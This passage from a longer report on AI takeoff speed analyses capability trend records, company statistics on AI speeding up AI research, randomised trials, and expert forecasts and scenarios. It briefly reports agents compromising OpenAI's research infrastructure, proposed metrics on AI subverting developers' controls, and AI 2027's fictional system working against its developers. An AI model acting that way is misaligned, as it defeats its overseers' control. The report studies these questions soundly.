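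The human times are uncertain too. Professionals attempted most tasks only a few times, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times as large as the normal difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It remains untested whether METR's stronger professionals tended to attempt the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

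A slope is estimated from many models, so random errors partly average out. Errors that shift every model by the same factor also cancel out of the slope. The size of a jump, however, may depend on only one or two models. These records are therefore better for detecting acceleration than jumps, which limits their use in studying continuity.

Adding new tasks can also change the measured growth rate. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, so growth looked about 26% faster although AI had not changed. That is more than half of the 40% acceleration that Epoch found in METR's record. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. The November update's figure of up to 27 hours seems to make her January forecast plausible again, but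 the update changed the tasks again, so the two numbers are hard to compare.

A deeper difficulty with scales, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, is that no existing measure of AI has equal units in the way that temperature does. A five-point gain at 170 need not be the same improvement as a five-point gain at 130. If so, scores can show which of two models is better but not whether the difference is a leap. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data by comparing each task's estimated difficulty for AI with how long it took people. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

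The flat part of the scale doesn't explain the recent acceleration, because horizons have been beyond it, at an hour or more, since March 2025. If anything, the flat part made earlier growth look faster than it was. Rescaling a graph can turn a gradually steepening curve into a straight line, but it can only make a genuine break look larger or smaller, not remove it. Claims about gradual acceleration therefore depend more on the choice of scale than claims about whether a jump occurred do.

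Even if AI improved a little every day, the public record would also rise in steps, because it changes only when a model is released. Between September 2024 and June 2026, Epoch's index reached a new record every 53 days and rose 2.2 points each time, on average. Companies may finish a model long before they release it. To check whether more frequent releases only made progress appear to accelerate, Epoch repeated its tests with daily values that rose evenly from one record to the next, and its main conclusions held.

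### What the records show about continuity

Since 2023, AI progress on these measures has been continuous in the sense that no single release was clearly more than a year ahead of its trend. Progress has also accelerated, and the largest change came with the new technique behind reasoning models. Their arrival brought a jump of less than a year, followed by faster growth. Yudkowsky's argument about a missing ingredient allows for a technique with a far larger effect, so this result slightly favours Christiano's view. However, one technique is a small sample, and Yudkowsky also expected ordinary trends until late in the process.

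The period is too short to rule out jumps in the future. Suppose that leaps of more than a year's progress happen at random, about four times every five years on average. The chance of seeing none in the three years and eight months from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2 would still be one in twenty, and at least one would be very likely during a three-year takeoff. The record does make a much higher frequency unlikely.

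Both records also leave out much of the work that matters for takeoff. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research taste, which drives the later stages of the AI Futures Model, suddenly improved, a long, smooth record of coding tasks would have given no warning, and nobody has a comparable record for taste itself. (Abilities can also appear suddenly while the underlying scores rise smoothly, which is a separate problem.)

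As in AI Impacts' historical cases, people did most of the research for most of this period, so we can't infer from the smooth trend what happens when the research effort depends on the latest model. One sign of stronger feedback would be gains that grow with each model generation, which Ord warned about. Claude Fable 5.2's five-point gain was more than twice the average gain of the preceding period, but o1's was larger, so it is too early to call this a pattern.

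Delays in detecting acceleration will matter more if feedback gets stronger. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method took about three months to detect a doubling in the pace of progress. That delay would be short relative to a decade-long takeoff, but it would take up a quarter of a takeoff that lasted a year.

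## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

A steeper capability curve doesn't show why progress sped up. For studying takeoff, the most useful measurement is how much faster AI research goes because AI does part of it. AI 2027 had to estimate this speed-up for each of its milestones, and the length of its predicted takeoff depended on those estimates.

AI companies are publishing more statistics about AI's role in their research, and readers often treat four different quantities as one. The figures for Anthropic show how much these quantities can differ.

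| Quantity | Figure for Anthropic | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 90% in September 2026 | Whether the code was worth writing |
| Code output per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level in spring 2026 | Whether a shortage of code was holding research back |
| Share of research and development led by AI | 26% in August 2026 | How much faster the work went |
| Rate of AI progress | About twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 | How much of the change AI caused |

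### Large gains on part of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast but doesn't help with the other 20. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI finished its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, a fivefold speed-up. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

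Amdahl's law, from computer science, says that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the parts that aren't sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a case at the company. As Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote more code, human code review became a bottleneck. Staff also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute for p. If writing code took 30% of researchers' time before AI, making it ten times as fast speeds up their work overall by only 37%, even when AI writes every line. Asking researchers how they spend their time now would also mislead, because it would understate how much of the work AI has taken over. In the 100-day example, the work AI can't help with has grown from 20% of the project to 71% (20 days of 28).

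### Anthropic's code and productivity figures

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. That figure counts lines merged for production use and is probably too low, because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. In a securities filing reported by Infobae in October, Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%.

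Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Anthropic partly agrees. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but it calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". According to the October filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The code may have been counted differently for the two figures, but nobody suggests that research sped up more than fivefold from one quarter to the next.

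Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would be unlikely to have assigned an engineer to those errors for four years, so counting the fixes as four years of research saved would exaggerate their value.

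Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the same kinds of projects. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It had less evidence for its February judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model. Anthropic (2025) supplemented survey answers from 132 engineers and researchers with interviews and usage records, but those don't show what the same people would have finished without AI.

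### From faster staff to faster progress

Even a correct figure for staff productivity is hard to convert into a rate of AI progress, since progress also depends on compute. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly 40-fold if the fourfold estimate is right. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower guess of about fivefold, if the gain amounts to every employee working faster. It also puts the gain required under the AI Futures Project's model at around eightfold.

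This disagreement matters more than it may seem to. Assume for simplicity that progress is proportional to staff speed raised to some fixed power. Each estimate then implies a different benefit from staff who work four times as fast:

| Source of estimate | Staff speed-up needed to double progress | Implied power | Progress if staff work 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 0.43 | 1.8 times |
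| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times |

Even if Redwood and Anthropic accepted the same poll, a year's worth of progress would take under seven months by Redwood's guess and more than nine months by Anthropic's.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 Risk Report, said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's estimate of a doubled pace instead compares the present with the past. If AI caused 80% of that increase, as METR guessed, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, and AI made research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The two statements are therefore compatible, though both rely heavily on judgement.

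### Work that AI leads

Anthropic has tried to measure autonomy more directly by estimating the share of work that AI leads. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic estimated that in August, Claude led 26% of the work under high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues put the March figure at 1%.

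Anthropic's own models rated the work to produce this estimate, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution. The estimate also measures AI's share of the work, not the resulting speedup. If AI did a representative 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if AI mostly led work that wasn't delaying research.

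OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June their total running time had been less than the staff's. The median researcher, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. However, running time and spending measure AI use rather than research progress, and both rise even when an agent is pursuing a bad idea.

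Other figures from OpenAI are closer to research output. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but available compute had also grown. Fewer researchers were asking other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. Agents succeeded more often than in January, but over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures, partly because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort.

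### Google DeepMind's contrary finding

Google DeepMind, where AI writes a similar share of the code, reached a more sceptical conclusion. As of September 2026, AI made 91.3% of its code changes, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9% of its merge requests (proposals to add code to a shared codebase) counted as fully autonomous, meaning a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. In October, Decrypt reported that DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and DeepMind attributed one model's above-trend score to extra compute and organisational investment.

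In an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He used the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, though it usually suggests AI that builds them alone.

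The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, even steady progress takes more research effort each year, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. Without AI, progress might then have slowed, which a steady index can't show. AI can therefore be a major factor in progress without accelerating it. More frequent releases wouldn't prove that progress had accelerated, because a company can release the same progress in smaller steps.

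### Trials with and without AI

These company statistics all lack a comparison group. METR provided one in early 2025 with a randomised trial of 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

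Those models are now old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The developers' mistaken beliefs are still a reason to distrust polls, and Anthropic cites METR's research on this point when it discounts its own fourfold estimate. However, the developers were working on code they knew extremely well, where an assistant can help least, and none of them was doing AI research for the trial.

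METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the earlier study needed 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were the most likely to be missing. Some developers refused to join because they would have to work without AI part of the time. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have affected who took part.

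This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the others. AI would cut the total time by 25%. But if the developer is only willing to do the other five without AI, and so submits only those, the trial would show no benefit. Time had also become harder to measure, because some developers ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited. In February 2026 METR announced that it would change the trial's design.

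Tests of AI working alone avoid these recruitment problems, but they cover narrower tasks. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much the original program could be improved.

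In a more open-ended test, two researchers spent about a week working on ways for a weak AI to supervise a stronger one. They closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Claude-based agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. Tests like these show that AI can be very fast once someone has defined success, but they don't show how much of research consists of defining it.

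### Common metrics and better experiments

Each company currently chooses which statistics to report, and Tadepalli points out that it is unclear whether these matter most for forecasting an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports. They propose measuring the fraction of research contributions that AI produces, the pace of algorithmic progress, and how companies divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Other proposed metrics include how researchers divide their time and incidents in which an AI subverts its developers' controls.

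Giving outside evaluators access would also help, although it doesn't make the evidence public. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even people who saw this evidence thought much of it could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

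Better reporting still wouldn't show how far AI labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from company records, and Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers need to run experiments on the question. A company could give similar teams different amounts of compute and compare their results, or hold compute fixed and vary the number of researchers.

An experiment would have to change a team's staff or compute by a large amount to show how well one substitutes for the other. Suppose people and compute start out equally important. If they are good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 2), doubling the staff with the same compute raises research output by 46%. If they are poor substitutes (a σ of 0.5), it raises output by 33%. Research output is so hard to measure that an experiment could easily miss the difference. Cutting a team's compute to a tenth would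 be more revealing, because the team would keep 43% of its output if σ is 2 but only 18% if σ is 0.5. Companies may be reluctant to cut a productive team's compute that much, and results from a short trial might not apply after people had time to adjust their methods.

OpenAI had something close to an accidental experiment in the summer of 2026. After agents compromised its research infrastructure, it restricted some training, and in August it added tighter rules for its Astra model. In the following week, the computing power allocated to the Astra-class work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%. The episode shows how easily compute moves between projects, which is a problem for any experiment that restricts only one of them. OpenAI's figures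 don't measure how much research progress the company lost.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, focuses instead on elasticities that researchers could measure directly. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. For example, if making models 10% more efficient raises research output by about 3%, the elasticity is about 0.3. Measuring the elasticity at each step of the feedback loop would help show whether the loop can sustain itself. Tadepalli's task-based estimates need more assumptions but make better use of historical data.

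Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, write that productivity gains from automation have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. However, an elasticity measured today, like the estimates of r, may not reliably predict what happens when people have only a few tasks left.

### The last human tasks

The formula for partial speed-ups shows why the last stage of automation could be gradual or abrupt. The table gives the overall speed-up under two assumptions about how fast AI does its share of the work.

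| Share of the original work that AI does | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

Automating the last 1% of the work makes research eleven times faster if AI is a thousand times as fast as people, but hardly changes the pace if AI is only ten times as fast. If automation advanced by one percentage point a month, the elevenfold speedup would happen in a single month, even though AI's abilities had not improved unusually fast in any month. The two cases are almost identical at 50% automation, and even at 80% the difference is no larger than the current disagreement about how to interpret Anthropic's poll. Measurements taken early in automation therefore can't show which case applies.

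The formula is also stricter than real research, because it requires every task in a fixed proportion. Researchers can sometimes make up for weak judgement by running more experiments. Tadepalli allows for this by letting an abundance of automated work partly replace the rest. In his model, with a share α of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, research output can reach at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

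times what people could produce alone. With no substitution between tasks (σ = 0), automating 80% of them gives a limit of five, as in the 100-day project. With his σ of 0.61, the limit is about 62. Research could then become very fast long before AI took over the last tasks, if there was enough compute to run the AI. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the others.

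The most likely candidates are choosing problems and judging results. OpenAI classified its agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings, and high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. The best model's proposal was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

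Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when people did badly. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models beat it only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence that the models' judgement is improving gradually, but choosing the next step in a session is much easier than choosing what a laboratory should study for a year.

Anthropic argues that progress could keep accelerating even if AI never acquires good research taste, because most advances come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and each person could direct far more of this work than before. Amdahl's law supports the argument only up to a point, since people who direct ten times as much work also have ten times as many results to judge. A useful measure would be how long finished work waits for a human decision. If that wait grew as AI's share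 of the work rose, human decisions would be delaying a growing amount of research, and automating them could clear the backlog quickly.

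## Expert surveys, forecasts and scenario exercises

Company records describe research that people still direct, so much of what can be said about the period after AI takes over that work is judgement. In surveys and forecasting panels, respondents express their judgement as probabilities. Scenario writers use theirs to construct a consistent sequence of events, and participants in tabletop exercises decide how to respond to simulated events.

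### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, the team contacted people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues and offered them $50 to reply. They got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each person saw a random subset of the questions, so only about 300 answered each question about an intelligence explosion.

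Those questions start from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated how likely it was that, a stated number of years later, technology would be advancing dramatically faster, and how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions. They also judged how likely the feedback argument was to be broadly correct. In that argument, AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress over ten times faster within five years.

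| Median answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years after | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years after | 50% | 60% |
| Feedback argument broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% |

These answers describe a much slower takeoff than most of the models do. Interpolating between the two- and 30-year answers on a logarithmic time scale gives an even chance of vastly superhuman AI 17 or 18 years after HLMI, though other curves move this by a few years. Davidson's best guess was less than a year from AGI to superintelligence, even though AGI is the earlier starting point because HLMI also includes physical work.

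Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, but, oddly, their views on what would follow didn't change. Perhaps ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the year's other developments gave no evidence about takeoff speed. Or most respondents may never have thought much about the question and picked a round number.

The effects of wording favour the second explanation. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when they would be able to do every *occupation*. The two should arrive at about the same time, yet the 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Respondents asked to name the year for a given probability put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while others asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The questions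 about progress after HLMI used only fixed years, which tend to produce later dates, so the slow takeoff in the table may partly reflect the form of the questions.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have no known special skill at forecasting, and cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers as a group don't dismiss an intelligence explosion, but I would not use it to choose between a two-year takeoff and a twenty-year one.

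### Panels that forecast faster AI research

Forecasting panels try to improve on surveys by defining events precisely enough to check later. They often include superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, this threefold acceleration would mean growth of a thousandfold a year.

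The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. They then answered again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians were now 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, and METR concluded that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement. But nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters. Taken literally, the experts' medians imply that AI's success at month-long research would be almost no evidence to them about whether progress would triple. With eight people, that may just be noise. Medians also needn't be consistent with each other in the way one person's probabilities should be.

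The two groups disagreed much more about consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. They still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. So part of the apparent dispute about takeoff speed is about how much the physical world would change if AI research sped up.

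The acceleration question is still open. METR's time horizon measures something different, but by November 2026 it was doubling about every 110 days, compared with a historical average of 210. That is about 1.9 times the old pace. A threefold acceleration would mean doubling every 70 days.

The institute's larger project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* with 339 experts. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public, and returns to the same people with new questions. The results of such surveys are easy to misreport, as an early question about the pace of progress shows. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI compressing years of research into days or weeks. Panelists had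 actually estimated the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out.

LEAP mostly asks its panel to forecast levels, but two levels and the time between them imply a speed. In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's stricter time horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a starting value of 1.5 hours on 20 April and a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year, or one doubling every 216 days. METR's ordinary 50% horizon had recently been doubling every 131 days, a rate that would have given 5.8 hours by the end of the year. The median expert also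 gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take nearly three years. Together these forecasts imply a sharp slowdown, though I doubt many panelists would put it that way, because they answered each question separately and nobody asked them for a growth rate.

### How the forecasts have turned out

METR had measured an 80% time horizon of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview by 8 May, three days before that survey closed. Other forecasts have been less accurate.

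| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025: superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Gold in July 2025 |
| Best score on a set of hard programming problems: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 (median expert) | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

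The olympiad figures come from Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the programming forecast from Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the last forecast from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even later date, expecting it to take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems.

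A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. Christiano's forecast of 8% would have scored about as badly as the experts' forecast.

These misses are not independent. If AI generally improves faster than people expect, they will underestimate progress on every question, so three misses may be little more evidence than one. The institute also has reason to publicise the surprising cases. The programming result is shaky because the set had only 15 problems, of which the winning model solved five, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the institute's post.

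Even so, the errors all run in the same direction, and they can't be blamed on group forecasting as such. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Panels seem to have had particular trouble with AI. But every resolved question above concerns how good AI would be at something by some date, so none tests whether anyone can forecast how progress will change once AI does the research.

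### Scenarios that have to hold together

In a 2022 list of research questions, Karnofsky proposed writing the most plausible detailed story of a fast takeoff and of a slow one. Each story would have to specify how much chips and software improve as more money and talent go into them, which uses of AI can spread without waiting for people, and how much compute transformative AI needs. He suspected that many such stories would contradict themselves, leaving fewer plausible ones. For example, he found it hard to combine a very slow takeoff with transformative AI arriving within a few decades.

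Adding dates to a takeoff scenario can rule it out. In Karnofsky's slow takeoff, people widely accept that transformative AI is near, or already here, well over a decade before any point of no return. A scenario that puts the point of no return in 2035 therefore needs that acceptance before 2025, which didn't happen, so the writer has to choose a later date or a faster takeoff. Similarly, a six-week takeoff can't include five generations of models if each takes three months to train. The writer has to find another source of speed, perhaps a large stock of idle compute or improvements that need no retraining.

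AI 2027 is the best-known attempt to write such a path in full. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as each of its AI systems speeds up work on the next. China steals one of the models. Later the company finds signs that its newest system is working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In one the race continues, and in the other the developers slow down. The companion forecasts estimate the speed-up at each stage, so a reader who finds a month's events implausible can usually trace them to a specific estimate.

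A scenario this detailed is unlikely to happen exactly as written, even if every part is reasonable. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 11%. The authors therefore scored their predictions mainly by how fast progress was compared with the scenario. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. The authors measured progress in 2025 at 65% of the scenario's speed, and at that pace the coder would take 35 months and arrive in spring 2028. At their later estimate of 70% to 90%, it would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028.

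AI progress has so far been slower than AI 2027 predicted and faster than the expert panels predicted. Scoring forecasts on pace treats every predicted event that hasn't happened as late, but some, such as the merger of China's AI projects, may never happen.

### Acting out a takeoff

In a tabletop exercise, the organisers describe a situation and players act as governments, companies or advisers. In each round, the players choose what to do and the organisers decide what happens next. Games like this informed AI 2027, and RAND ran a series in 2024 about the aftermath of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's 2026 review, reports that players' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

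These games provide evidence about decisions, and they support the claim that takeoff speed matters to those decisions. They are not evidence of which speed is likely, because if the organisers write a six-month takeoff into the scenario, every run of the game will have one.

Games could still help researchers study takeoff speed. The simulations in earlier sections mostly leave out governments that seize a project, stop it or fund it heavily, and players do all of these things. Organisers could also run the same game with different takeoffs. Half the groups might see AI improve steadily for two years, while the other half see little progress for 20 months and then a leap. If the second half had made no useful preparations by month 20, that would suggest warning matters more than total time. However, players know that nothing real is at stake and that the game will include something dramatic.

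### RAND's review of the methods

The calibration problem is central to RAND's review. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it happens once and hasn't happened yet, and success on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to it. The review cites an analysis of 95 past predictions of when AI would reach human level. The analysis found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

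It also attributes much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement to definitions. People with similar training in the same organisation can look at the same data and reach very different conclusions. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a case from an expert workshop in July 2025 in which some observers saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

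RAND advises treating forecasts as aids to planning. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and the review recommends preparing for a short path to AGI in the same way, with observable triggers for changing the plan. Two such triggers are AI completing software projects that last several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither had clearly happened by November 2026, when METR's longest reported time horizon was 27 hours and Anthropic most recently estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development. At METR's latest doubling time, AI would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027, so a planner who adopted the first trigger should already be working on the revised plan.

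Language models wrote most of the review's text from outlines by the lead researcher. The human authors checked every reference and are confident that any remaining errors don't materially affect the conclusions. I compared the review's account of the AI authors survey with the original and found mistakes that do matter for one of those conclusions. The review's summary defines HLMI correctly, but a later chapter describes it as AI that matches a typical person in most professions, which is a much lower bar. That definition comes from an older survey, done for Bostrom's 2014 book and described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025). The summary also says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, although the instructions in the AI authors survey were to "think feasibility, not adoption".

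The 69-year gap between the survey's two dates is mostly a sign that the answers were unstable, since the two targets were nearly the same. Better definitions would not fix that instability. Both mistakes obscure this by making the gap look like a sensible response to two different targets.

The review also mixes up speed and continuity. It suggests that AI 2027 may be consistent with a gradual takeoff because reaching AGI soon doesn't imply a discontinuity afterwards. The takeoff could indeed be continuous, but the review itself describes a gradual takeoff as one that unfolds over years, and in AI 2027 superintelligence arrives about a year after the superhuman coder.

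### A question about continuity that could be scored

Few surveys or question sets ask about jumps in a way that lets anyone check the answers later. The AI authors survey comes closest, with a question about past progress. Most respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it. *Long list of AI questions*, a large collection of proposals for forecasters, includes questions about when a model will get full marks on a benchmark and how far the compute needed for a given result will fall. The answer to either question could be the same whether progress jumped or climbed steadily. METR's acceleration question has the same problem. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, a single 10,000-fold discovery in two otherwise ordinary years would meet its threshold, and so would two years of smooth, very fast growth.

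Individual forecasters sometimes do separate the two. Greenblatt wrote in 2025 that most of the futures in which AI fully automates AI research before 2028 now seemed to him to involve a fairly large breakthrough that breaks the trend. A panel could score that kind of belief if it had a fixed rule for what breaks a trend. AI Impacts' method and Epoch's index are enough to write one:

**Will any AI model released in 2027 or 2028 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index that amounts to a jump of at least six months?**

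- The trend is the slope of a straight line through the record scores of the two years before the model's release.
- The size of the jump is the model's gain over the previous record, divided by that slope, minus the time since the previous record.
- All scores come from the index as Epoch publishes it 90 days after the release, so that early errors have time to wash out.
- The question is void if Epoch stops publishing the index.

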